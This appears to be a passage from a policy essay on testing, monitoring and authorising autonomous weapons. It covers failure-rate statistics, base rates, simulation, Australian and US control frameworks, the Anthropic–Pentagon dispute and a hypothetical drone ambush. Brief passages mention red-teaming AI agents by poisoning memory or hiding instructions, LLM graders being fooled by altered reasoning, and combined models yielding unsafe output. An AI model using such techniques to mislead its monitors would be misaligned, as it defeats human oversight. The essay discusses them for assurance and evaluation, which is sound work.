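However many trials testers run, the bound holds only for the conditions they sampled. Let u be the share of real use that falls outside those conditions. If nobody knows what the weapon will do there, the cautious assumption is that it always fails. The worst-case bound is then:

(1 − u)p + u

With p = 0.1% and u = 10%, this comes to 10.09%. The 2,995 clean trials have almost no effect on the result, and even a million more inside the same envelope could not bring it below 10%. To get the worst case under 1%, the Navy would have to reduce u to about 0.9%.

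A weapon will rarely fail every time it meets something new. If it fails half the time outside the envelope, its overall failure rate is about 5%. But to support that estimate of one half, the Navy would need to test the weapon in the conditions it had left out. Image-recognition software commonly becomes less accurate when the camera, location or weather differs from its training pictures, so an optimistic assumption is hard to defend.

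The value of u also depends on people other than the testers. A commander can reduce it by launching only in conditions like those tested, and an enemy can increase it by introducing a new decoy. The Navy can estimate u by checking the recordings of returned drones for how often they met traffic, weather or jamming outside the tested range. That estimate may be too low, because the drones that don't return may have met the strangest conditions.

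### What "95% confident" means

The 95% in these bounds describes the test method. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, 2,995 trials in a row without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time. A commander could easily mistake the 95% for the chance that a particular target is hostile.

A detector's accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a drone watches a road on which 1 vehicle in 20 is hostile. Its software detects 95% of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Of 2,000 vehicles, 100 are hostile, and the software flags 95 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 1,900, so half of its alarms are wrong even though both of its error rates are only 5%.

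The share of hostile vehicles on the road, known as the base rate, makes the difference.

| Share of vehicles that are hostile | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 5 | 83% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |

If testers use equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, they will correctly report that 95% of alarms were right. A commander who sends the same drone to an ordinary road will get the result in one of the lower rows. The software's confidence score for each detection can have the same flaw, because engineers may have calibrated it on images with far more tanks than any real road has.

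If 1 vehicle in 20 is hostile, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.26% for 95% of alarms to be correct. They could instead add a second sensor with the same error rates and require both to agree. If the sensors erred independently, both would flag about 90 hostile vehicles and five others. But a decoy that fools one sensor may fool both. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003 probably made this kind of shared error. The commander can also choose a place and time with less civilian traffic, which raises the share of vehicles that are hostile without changing the software.

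### Simulation and adversarial testing

Few armed forces can afford 2,995 live flights, so most of the trials have to take place in simulation. A computer can repeat a search thousands of times and vary the weather, traffic and enemy tactics. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests slowing down simulations of fast systems so that people can examine each decision, and speeding up simulations of slow ones, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol, so that people stay attentive. An officer who has watched Petrel's choices this way would know better what to expect of it.

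A simulation can show only the problems that its designers included. The Patriot training simulator lacked the false missile tracks, so no number of runs would have revealed how crews would react to them. In the formula above, anything missing from the simulator belongs in u. Testers can check a simulator by repeating some of its scenarios with real drones and comparing the results, but matching results on calm days don't show that the simulator is accurate for storms.

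In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, a separate team tries to make the system fail. For Petrel, the team would build decoys, jam signals and disguise boats. For an AI agent, it might plant false information in the agent's memory or hide instructions in a document the agent will read. This can uncover failures that random sampling would take years to find.

The results are hard to turn into a failure rate. If a red team fools Petrel in five of 20 attempts, the drone will not necessarily fail a quarter of the time in service, because the team chose difficult cases. If the team never succeeds, the drone may be robust, or the team may have lacked time, money or imagination. A real enemy will also have months to study captured drones.

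### Acceptable results and bad decisions

Richard and colleagues next propose that testers be able to recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable. In their example, an agent recommends transferring two units. One is a maintenance unit, which would move between support areas. The other protects the main attack and would be moved an hour before the attack begins. Both transfers are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples one example from each category may check the harmless one and miss the dangerous one.

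Testers therefore have to examine the steps that led to a result. For Petrel, this would include checking whether the drone attacked the right boat for the right reason. If it recognised the boat by a range marker floating nearby, it may fail in the war even though it passed the test.

People cannot read thousands of these records, so developers use language models to grade them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%. They conclude that these graders are better suited to sorting cases for human review than to certifying a system.

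The third claim about specifying behaviour is that software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before they take place. A separate program might block any order that lacks the required authorisation, whatever the agent recommends. This is one of the paper's most useful ideas for weapons, because the check works without radio contact. Petrel's software could block attacks outside its box or after 40 minutes.

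Engineers can write precise rules about position and time, but they can't make "never attack a civilian vessel" equally precise, because the checking program would need data on which vessels are civilian, and the drone's classifier may be the only source of that data. Richard and colleagues recognise a similar limit and recommend formal rules for the boundaries of a mission, not for its general purpose.

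### Monitoring and retesting

An AI agent's behavior can change without a software update, because what it stores in memory affects what it does next. In the paper's naval scenario, an officer who takes over the watch inherits the agent's picture of nearby ships. The picture mixes what sensors observed with what the agent inferred earlier, and the officer can't tell which is which. Nobody has changed the program, so nothing prompts a retest.

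Richard and colleagues want evidence that monitors can tell real changes in an agent's behaviour from ordinary variation, that people can trace the cause of those changes, and that corrections will reach every part of the system in time. Testers would first run the same task repeatedly to measure how much the results normally vary. Once the agent is in service, they could give a sample of its real inputs to a frozen copy of the approved system and compare the two sets of answers.

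Monitoring has its own weaknesses. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can treat a slow decline as normal. An enemy who learns the alarm threshold can stay just below it. The paper also notes that existing monitors mostly track changes in data and are less mature at tracking what agents do.

When a weapon is out of contact, nobody receives the alarm. An onboard monitor can only make Petrel abandon its attack or return, and somebody has to decide before launch how readily it should do so. A frozen copy would also reveal little about Petrel, because the drone's software should stay the same during a flight. The enemy's behaviour is more likely to change, which can make old test results irrelevant.

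For that reason, the paper recommends specifying when evidence expires and naming a person or body responsible for what remains uncertain. The Navy might decide that Petrel's results lapse after six months, or as soon as intelligence reports a new decoy. A commander could then check before launch whether the results were still valid.

If engineers update Petrel's software every month and repeat all 2,995 trials each time, they will need almost 36,000 trials a year. They can rerun a smaller set that covers the changed functions, but then they have to justify assuming that the update changed nothing else. That is difficult with machine-learning software, where retraining to recognise one new boat can alter how the program classifies others. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from the regulation of medical devices, where a manufacturer can get advance approval for a limited range of changes.

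### Agents and drones that work together

The remaining four claims deal with groups of agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans reconnaissance. Each produces a sound plan, but they assume different timetables, so the combined plan fails. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the conflict.

Safe systems can also become unsafe when engineers combine them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by using two AI models together, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. The experiment did not involve military software, but it is a good reason to test the whole combination. Testers would also need to plant known errors and follow them from one agent to the next, because a mistake can look more credible each time another agent repeats it.

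The main lesson for drones is Richard and colleagues' warning that systems built on the same one or two AI models can fail together for the same reason. The 5% figure for 50 launches assumed that errors are independent, which is unlikely when every drone runs identical software. Because the drones tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one makes a mistake may be lower than 5%, but a single fault could lead to dozens of wrong attacks.

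Several steps in an assurance case therefore depend on people judging whether the simulator is realistic, whether the red team was good enough, and whether the old test results still apply. Those people should not all work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Pentagon's chief weapons tester in 1983, after scandals over inadequate testing. Its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, which gives the office some independence from the services that buy weapons.

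In May 2025 Hegseth ordered drastic cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he said that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Former senior defence officials said the cuts could get weapons into use faster but risked removing independent oversight.

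GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the office in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173. The remaining staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work under a support contract stopped. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The loss of posts is documented, but much of the evidence about the effects comes from employees, who have their own reasons to oppose cuts.

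The administration then proposed to cut the office's funding as well, from $336.1 million in fiscal 2026 to $112.4 million in 2027, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Congress had already required the Pentagon by law to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft.

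The office may be especially likely to miss cheap autonomous weapons. The services can develop them through a faster route called middle-tier acquisition. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which draws on the GAO audit, only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026. Testing staff had told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid some tests. If Petrel were one of the efforts left off the list, the Navy might be left to check its own tests.

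The letter, from Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress, also objected that the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the Pentagon said the cuts would save money. The office's staff could never have run thousands of trials of every drone themselves. Their more important work was to examine whether the services' test results supported the claims, which requires experienced people more than test ranges.

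### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

A supplier can also try to limit how the military uses its software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company would not allow the military to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in Pentagon systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information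 officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" to conclude that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk covered by the law. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

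The Pentagon's position has a reasonable basis. Commanders and elected governments answer for the use of force, and a company's contract terms are a poor substitute for military law. A military that plans around a model also needs to know that the supplier won't forbid an operation halfway through a war. But the developer usually knows more than the customer about how its model fails. If a developer refuses to support a use, a commander should want to know whether the reason is ethical, technical or both.

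Neither side's contract language shows how reliable the software is. "Any lawful use" leaves open whether a particular use would be lawful, which depends partly on how well the software distinguishes civilians from combatants. A ban on use in autonomous weapons does not show how often Claude would choose the wrong target, and the appeals court ruled on supply-chain risk, not reliability. Someone would still have to define the conditions of use, run the trials and defend the argument that connects them.

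The removal order creates more of this work. Test results for an agent built on Claude don't establish how the same agent will behave with another company's model, even if the tools, instructions and screens stay the same. By the reasoning of Richard and colleagues, a headquarters that changes the model needs to measure the new system's normal behaviour and decide which old results still apply.

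## Written authorisation before launch: Australian and US proposals

A commander with good test results still has to decide whether they apply to a particular launch. Writers in Australia and the United States have proposed ways to prepare and record that decision. The Australian work starts from an account of all the points at which people control a weapon.

### Australia's system of control

In 2019 Australia gave a paper on its "system of control" to the United Nations experts discussing autonomous weapons. Under this system, people control a weapon through many decisions over many years, and don't necessarily have to watch it at the moment of attack. *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (Sanders, 2024) compares this with the controls on an ordinary rifle. A government decides to buy it, testers check that it works, lawyers check that it is lawful, instructors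 train the soldier, and orders limit when the soldier may fire. An autonomous weapon could lawfully attack without any human action after launch if the equivalent controls on it are good enough.

The table groups the system's nine stages, mostly following Devitt's summary. Australia expects an auditable trail of decisions, and the last column lists the documents each stage would normally add to that trail.

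| Stage | What people decide or check | Likely record |
|---|---|---|
| Law, policy and design | What the weapon is for, where the force may use it, and which safeguards engineers must build in | Requirements, design limits, early legal advice |
| Testing and weapons review | How reliably it performs, where it fails, and whether it is lawful | Test reports, list of limitations, legal review |
| Acceptance and training | Whether the force should accept it and whether users are proficient | Acceptance certificate, training records |
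| Selection and parameter setting | Which weapon to send and within what limits | Mission settings and the reasons for them |
| Deployment | Whether the government approves and the force is ready | Government approval, readiness certificates |
| Use | Which targets to attack, and under which rules of engagement | Launch order and authorisations |
| After-action evaluation | What happened and what should change | Weapon logs, evaluation report |

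Sanders, a lawyer who served in the Australian Army for several decades, warns that because armed forces already do most of these things, a ministry could adopt the system just by relabelling its existing paperwork. With so many people involved, each may also assume that somebody else has dealt with the law. The testers of Petrel, the hypothetical drone that hunts missile boats, might assume that orders will keep it away from busy straits, while the commander assumes that they tested it in one.

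A decision at one stage can also rule out attacks at a later one. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on the military situation, the time and the place. Planners can bar Petrel from any attack where these factors matter if it cannot assess them. Sanders wants governments to decide which rules of war depend so heavily on context that a person must apply them in real time. As of 2024, Australia had not done this or set the standard a weapon must meet at each stage.

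Newer rules address shared responsibility more directly. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires a named "Accountable Officer" for each AI system at every point in its life. When the job passes to someone else, for example as a weapon moves from purchase into service, the department must document the transfer. The outgoing officer must first record and accept the system's risks and limitations and explain them to the successor.

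That would have helped with Patriot, whose testers knew about faults that the training courses never covered. But the policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who are mainly responsible for equipment. The policy does not specify whether a commander who launches a weapon becomes its Accountable Officer, although all officials remain accountable for their own decisions. A written launch authorisation would add the commander's name to the chain.

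### When the software changes after a weapons review

*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) describes weapons reviews as part of how Australia keeps new weapons within acceptable systems of control. Reviewers can assess a bullet by how often it hits a target at a given distance. Sanders explains that for an autonomous weapon, they also need to know whether the software interprets its sensor data correctly and whether the weapon can abort if something else comes within range of the explosion. A software update can affect both of these abilities.

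An autonomous weapon's software probably won't change during an attack. An interviewee in *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* says that designers mostly prevent AI weapons from learning from their own engagements because that would be far too risky. Changes instead come as updates between missions, and someone can hold back each update until a lawyer has reviewed it.

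Australian staff must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether a weapon needs a review and at what stages, "as required throughout the technology life cycle". This allows repeated reviews, but the Australian Department of Defence sets no threshold for a new one. The American directive sets the threshold at a substantial change, a term open to interpretation. Both systems also depend on someone telling the lawyers when a weapon is updated.

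One practical solution would be for lawyers to list the facts they relied on when they approved a version. For Petrel, these might include the class of boat it attacks, its error rate, its maximum search time and its ability to abort. Engineers would compare every update with the list. Even a fix that looks routine, such as correcting a fault in the fuel gauge, would make one of those facts untrue if it let Petrel search for 50 minutes instead of 40. Retraining the image-recognition software could affect nearly everything on the list, so testers would have to measure the error rate again before the lawyers could rely on it.

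The list would not cover changes outside the software. If the enemy starts hiding missile boats among fishing vessels, the old legal advice may no longer hold even though Petrel has not changed. Intelligence officers therefore need the list as well.

Governments have no common method for any of this, so two allies that use the same drone could reach different conclusions about the same update. At expert meetings that Australia convened in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025, officials described their own practices. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the report of the Geneva meeting, describes this sharing as voluntary.

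### The advance control directive

Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, points out that some autonomous systems act too fast for people to follow, while others do so little for so long that people stop paying attention. Devitt proposes that the commander do the slow, careful thinking beforehand and record it in an "advance control directive", which authorises what the system may do while nobody can intervene.

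The model is the advance care directive in medicine, which emerged in the 1970s. Patients use one to refuse treatments they would not want near the end of life, such as tube feeding or resuscitation. If they later lose the ability to decide, doctors and a trusted relative or friend follow the document.

Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the military version. The commander would describe the system and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, and the applicable legal obligations. The document would also cover the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, safety procedures, what to do with damaged equipment, and what the system must record. Finally, it would separate behaviour the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised, so that if Petrel mistook a ferry for a missile boat, investigators could see who had vouched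 for the recognition software and who had chosen to use it near a ferry route.

In Devitt's proposal, a team including lawyers and experts in simulation, decision-making, technology and operations would prepare the directive with the commander. They would run the system through simulated missions, adjust its limits and write down what it should do in each situation. Commanding officers would sign the directive. More senior commanders would need to understand its main decision points and would accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. The first directive for a new weapon might take a lot of work, but later ones could reuse much of it.

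Devitt reports that an advance care directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with medical experts than if there was only one conversation. By the same reasoning, a commander's signature after a five-minute briefing should count for little. Devitt also argues that commanders who receive only partial information, chosen to serve someone's agenda, cannot be morally responsible for what they sign. The staff who selected the information would then have to answer for it. But a commander who avoids asking awkward questions should not be excused as readily.

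Devitt's directive covers a specified period without communication, but its nine suggested contents do not include an expiry date for the directive itself, and it needs one. A commander can change the directive until contact is lost. After that, no new order can reach the weapon, so an onboard timer has to end its permission to attack. The directive should also lapse earlier if the facts it relies on change. If a commander signs at noon for a launch at six, and at three o'clock a ferry company announces an extra evening crossing, the noon signature should no longer be enough to authorise the launch.

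Devitt cites a review by the palliative-care physician Sean Morrison, who found extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. Devitt takes this as a serious warning for anyone planning to use autonomous systems in a confusing war. The reply is that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, which nobody can do with an illness.

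There are two other differences. A relative at the bedside can interpret a vague instruction, but a drone has nobody with it to do that. Patients also decide about their own bodies, whereas the people beneath a drone have not agreed to anything. Devitt acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. The analogy is a good guide to how carefully a commander should prepare, but it cannot show that the commander has a right to attack.

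### Authorising what nobody can foresee

A sceptic could object that, even with all this preparation, people can only authorise what they can foresee. On Devitt's own account, a person is morally responsible for a decision only if they could reasonably have foreseen its consequences. War is full of surprises, so on this view the commander's signature covers only the events the planning team imagined.

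But commanders have always authorised attacks whose exact results they could not predict. Robert Work notes in a 2021 paper for CNAS that half the bombs American aircraft dropped over Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets. Nobody could foresee where a particular bomb would fall, but commanders knew roughly how widely the bombs would scatter. Work argues that people who order an attack with an uncertain outcome must also take responsibility for the uncertainty.

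This is a good reply if somebody has measured the uncertainty. Air forces could measure the scatter of their bombs by dropping them on a test range, but no one can measure how often software will be fooled by a trick the enemy has not yet invented. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that is 95% confident it has found an enemy truck, when the enemy has only put up cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A directive can prohibit attacks in unfamiliar conditions, but the weapon's software then has to recognise that the conditions are unfamiliar. Devitt concedes that this may be an intractable problem for AI in general.

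The objection is therefore much stronger against broad permissions than narrow ones. A commander who authorises attacks on any enemy vehicle in a valley for two days is relying on the software to deal with everything that might happen there. One who authorises attacks on armoured vehicles along a single road for an hour relies mainly on the time limit, the boundaries of the area and a recent check of the traffic. Something unforeseen could still go wrong in that hour, and the commander has to accept that risk knowingly. Over a crowded city, the possible harm may be too great to justify any authorisation.

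Narrow orders also have drawbacks. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led to disaster for the British. A drone that has lost contact cannot depart from such a plan as soldiers can. Commanders must also consider what the system should not ignore. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel on a secret mission should reveal its position to help a stranded boat carrying civilians. A directive that lists only permitted attacks would not cover that situation.

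### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux, an Army major, published his framework in January 2026 to give commanders guidance that the Pentagon's directive lacks. He counts nearly two dozen uses of the word "appropriate" in the directive. The four pillars of his framework are certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

Certification means that the people who plan or launch these weapons must qualify first. Deveraux proposes a formal Army skill qualification, with similar ones in the other services. His model is the course for joint fires observers (soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes), which combines classroom work with simulated missions that instructors assess. The new qualification would be separate from the Army's existing one for autonomous-systems engineers, since someone can understand the software well and still know little about planning an attack.

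Under the authority pillar, policy would specify which commanders may release which weapons. A division or joint task force might control weapons that search deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could launch less controversial ones. Deveraux warns against reserving every decision for the defense secretary or a regional commander, because units could then rarely use the weapons. The concern is reasonable, but a battalion staff will have fewer lawyers and intelligence analysts to question the plan than a higher headquarters would.

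For restrictions, Deveraux prefers a few general prohibitions plus limits that planners set for each mission. The Pentagon could, for example, forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones. His planning checklist would then require a unit to specify:

- flight paths, engagement areas, and how long the weapon may operate without human contact;
- which targets each type of weapon may attack in each phase of the operation;
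- why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon, such as jammed communications, a lack of air support or an emergency.

Deveraux calls these items a starting point, and they need additions. A unit could complete the list without estimating how many civilians are in the area, giving the weapon's error rate, or checking which software version the testers used.

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, provides a much longer list of 565 questions about risk, collected from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. The questions fall into 13 categories, including the presence of protected people, the adequacy of testing, and whether a mission's length or area invalidates the earlier risk assessment. The study suggests that commands use them as a checklist before an operation. No one can answer 565 questions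 before an urgent launch, but engineers, testers and lawyers could answer most of them months earlier and leave the commander only those that depend on conditions that day.

To ensure accountability after a mistake, Deveraux would give investigators the technical expertise to examine the software and have them study the whole mission, from the choice of target to the final order. He does not think a commander or operator should lose their job over every wrong attack. Units would report mishaps to a database modelled on the military's system for aviation safety, and the people who design the weapons, train the crews and plan missions would receive the lessons. The database resembles the incident repository in the Senate's defence bill, but the Pentagon could set it up without waiting for a law.

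Such a database depends on people's willingness to report. An officer who expects a report to end a career may describe a near miss as a normal flight. The Pentagon would have to separate reports made for learning from investigations that could lead to punishment, while still letting prosecutors collect evidence of a crime.

### How Work's principles compare

Deveraux builds on the seven principles in Work's CNAS paper. The two agree on most points but concentrate on different parts of the problem.

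| Question | Work | Deveraux |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start an attack? | Only people, within a responsible chain of command | Commanders at levels that policy sets for each weapon and theatre |
| What must they know? | The weapon's expected performance, the target, the surroundings and whether civilians are present | Enough for a certified staff to plan a legal attack and complete the checklist |
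| Must someone supervise the weapon? | No, if it stays within authorised limits | No, if planners have set suitable limits |
| What follows a mistake? | An investigation of any unintended attack on civilians | A technical investigation and a report to a shared database |

Work sets a stricter requirement for knowledge. His fourth principle requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to have "sufficient information" about all the matters in the table. A commander who didn't know about a ferry route because they had avoided awkward questions would fail to meet this requirement. Deveraux is more specific about the organisation that would supply this information. His framework identifies who needs training and where reports should go, which Work mostly leaves open.

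Work's seventh principle adds that commanders must act if they find evidence during a campaign that a weapon is not performing as expected. For weapons out of contact, that would usually mean stopping further launches until somebody has found the cause.

Both writers reject a rule that a person must always be able to intervene. Work cites the CBU-105 dispenser, whose 40 small warheads attack within seconds, so supervising each would take 40 operators. He also fears that a strict rule would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which need no supervision but often do more damage to whatever is nearby. The CBU-105 example supports his case when the attack is brief and someone has just selected the target group. It is much less persuasive for a drone that searches for several hours, because one operator could often supervise it if the radio worked.

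### An autonomous ambush on a supply route

One of Deveraux's hypothetical missions is a good test of these proposals. Small armed drones circle above a road the enemy needs to move ammunition and fuel. They are allowed to attack if they detect three or more vehicles together or a large fuel carrier, perhaps only during hours that suit a friendly offensive. Operators watch when they can, but the drones continue the mission if communications fail.

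Under Deveraux's framework, certified operators would help plan the mission, a commander with the right authority would publish the order, and the staff would set the boundaries, targets and times. Deveraux points out that some strikes might happen without anyone knowing. He proposes sending reconnaissance to check the results and using a digital system to track every drone.

Deveraux offers the three-vehicle rule only as an illustration, but it shows how a well-organised plan can still be dangerous. Three buses or three aid lorries would meet the rule, and a lone tanker may be supplying a hospital. In another of his missions, the drones attack only armoured or tracked vehicles. Applied here, that restriction would protect most civilians but also spare the lorries the mission is meant to stop.

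Work's fourth principle would require the commander to find out who uses the road. Suppose the staff expects four military convoys and six civilian groups of three or more vehicles during a six-hour night. If the drones attack every group, six of the ten attacks will be on civilians. Suppose instead that the drones carry recognition software that accepts 90% of military convoys and 5% of civilian groups. If they examine each group once and their errors are independent, there is still about a 26% chance of at least one attack on civilians.

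The commander could limit attacks to two hours of curfew, when the staff expects two military convoys and one civilian group. This would lower the risk to about 5%, but it would also lower the expected number of military convoys attacked from 3.6 to 1.8. Ambulance crews and fleeing families are the people most likely to break a curfew, so the staff should ask hospitals and aid agencies about planned journeys.

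An advance control directive would then cover what the drones should do if a convoy turns off towards a village, if military and civilian vehicles are mixed, or if a drone is damaged. In most of these cases the safest instruction is not to attack. The drones will follow that instruction only if they can recognise the situation, so testers should already have tried them in each situation.

### The resulting file

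A file combining the proposals could fit on a few pages, with the longer test and legal reports attached. The entries here are for the invented supply-route mission.

| Part | Entry | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Jamming prevents radio control, and no crewed aircraft are available | Operations officer |
| Envelope | 12 km of road, 02:00 to 04:00, dry weather; moving military convoys of three or more vehicles; no lone tankers | Brigade commander |
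| Test evidence | This software version accepted 180 of 200 military convoys (90%) and 20 of 400 civilian groups (5%) | Testers outside the brigade |
| Known limits | No tests in dust or snow; cannot read vehicle markings at night; cannot recognise surrender | Engineers and testers |
| Civilian presence | One group expected, based on three nights of surveillance; hospitals and aid agencies report no planned convoys | Intelligence officer |
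| Stop conditions | 04:00, the edge of the area, loss of reliable navigation or poor visibility; the drone then flies to an empty field and destroys itself | Certified operator, who checks the loaded settings |
| Approvals | Weapons review of this version, legal advice on this mission, commander's signature; all lapse at 04:00 or when any entry changes | Legal adviser and brigade commander |
| Logs | Settings and orders stay at headquarters; drones send images before attacking if they can; staff count the drones launched, used, returned and missing | Certified operator |

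The last column matters as much as the entries because the commander cannot personally check the 5% error rate, but can see who measured it and whether they had a stake in the result. After a wrong attack, investigators could tell whether the testers' figure was wrong, the intelligence officer missed an aid convoy, or the commander accepted a risk plainly stated in the file.

A brigade under pressure cannot write this file from scratch. Most of it would already exist, and staff would mainly need to update the traffic, weather and timing. Deveraux accepts that a unit about to be overrun can act with less certainty than one attacking a planned target. Commanders could prepare an emergency version with a smaller area and a shorter time limit, so they do not have to set those limits in a crisis.

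The commander should also consider the weapon's known limits when deciding. For example, drones that cannot read markings at night may not see a red cross on the roof of an ambulance. A commander who signs despite a recorded limit like this should write down why the risk is acceptable, because otherwise the file may show only that everybody knew about the problem.

### Whether humans are "always in the loop"

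Deveraux believes people always control autonomous weapons, so he argues that a human is always in the loop. He quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer who worked on AI ethics, as saying that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it. Deveraux would redefine the loop to include every decision about a weapon's design and use, which he says would rule out a weapon that is not under human control.

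This makes it harder for officers to blame a machine. Somebody chose the road, the hours and the three-vehicle rule, and investigators can ask why. But if no weapon can be outside human control, then "under human control" no longer distinguishes a careful launch from a careless one. Someone who buries a landmine on a path to a school also chooses where to put it and how much weight will set it off, so that mine would count as under human control too.

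Deveraux could fairly reply that the four pillars provide the real constraint, since a launch by an uncertified operator, or by a commander without the necessary authority, would fail his test. But these are mostly tests of procedure. He wants policy to affirm that when a trained and certified staff has planned a legal attack, it has exercised the appropriate human judgment. Under Work's similar sixth principle, any engagement that follows from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack meets the standard. Both standards depend mainly on whether the attack is lawful, and that depends on facts the staff may not have checked.

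For years, Patriot crews satisfied a rule on "positive human control" simply by having a person at the controls. A signed checklist could become the same kind of formality. Devitt raises a related concern that important decisions can turn into a box-ticking ritual, and Sanders warns that a force could adopt Australia's system in a "facile way".

The standard would be harder to meet if it tested the substance of a commander's decision. A force could set a maximum risk of a wrong attack for each type of mission and a maximum age for information about civilians, and require a more senior officer to approve any exception. It could also count how often commanders refuse or change a proposed launch. If they approve hundreds in a row without changes, it's more likely that they aren't reading the files than that the planners are excellent.

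Supporters of a stricter standard would still object that no one ever decides about the particular lorries that the drones destroy.

### Who should own training and doctrine

Deveraux wants the Pentagon to choose one lead organisation, or let each service choose its own, to write the course, keep the checklist up to date and run the mishap database. For the Army, he suggests the Fires Center of Excellence, which is responsible for artillery, or the Aviation Center of Excellence. Artillery officers already plan attacks on targets they cannot see, so the Fires Center seems the more natural choice for weapons that soldiers launch and do not expect to get back.

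Since he wrote, a larger candidate has appeared. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for US Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and have some powers that normally belong to the services. Vincent reports that the planning team was due to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December and to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, add that each service will set up its own component of the command.

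The command could sensibly run a common certification course, so that an operator who moved from a Navy drone to an Army one would already know how to read an error rate or set a time limit. The service components could teach what is specific to each weapon, since searching open sea has little in common with searching a supply route.

This organisation is a less obvious choice to write the restrictions or keep the mishap database. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, while "winning the cost exchange" with an enemy. An organisation that leaders judge by how many drones it fields has a reason to keep the checklist short and to accept mishaps as a consequence of moving quickly. The chief weapons tester would be a more independent keeper of the database, but that office would first need to recover some of the staff it lost in 2025.

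The command also needs legislation before it can become a full combatant command. According to the planning memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act. Units may receive autonomous weapons before the command begins operating. Deveraux advises giving the job to an existing organisation now and moving it later if a better one appears. The first operators would then at least have passed a course.

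## Drones in Ukraine that attack after losing their radio link

Russia and Ukraine have already used drones that can finish an attack on their own, mainly because of jamming. The pilot of a typical attack drone watches video from its camera and steers it by radio, so an enemy who blocks the radio usually defeats the drone. Hills and distance can also cut the signal. According to CSIS, most unmanned systems that lose their signal fall out of the sky or drift off course.

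One remedy for jamming is to steer the drone through an optical fibre that unwinds behind it, which a jammer cannot affect. But the cable adds weight, shortens the flight and leaves less capacity for explosives, as Bondar (2026) explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS study. The other remedy is terminal guidance, in which a small computer on the drone uses the camera to steer it for the last part of the flight.

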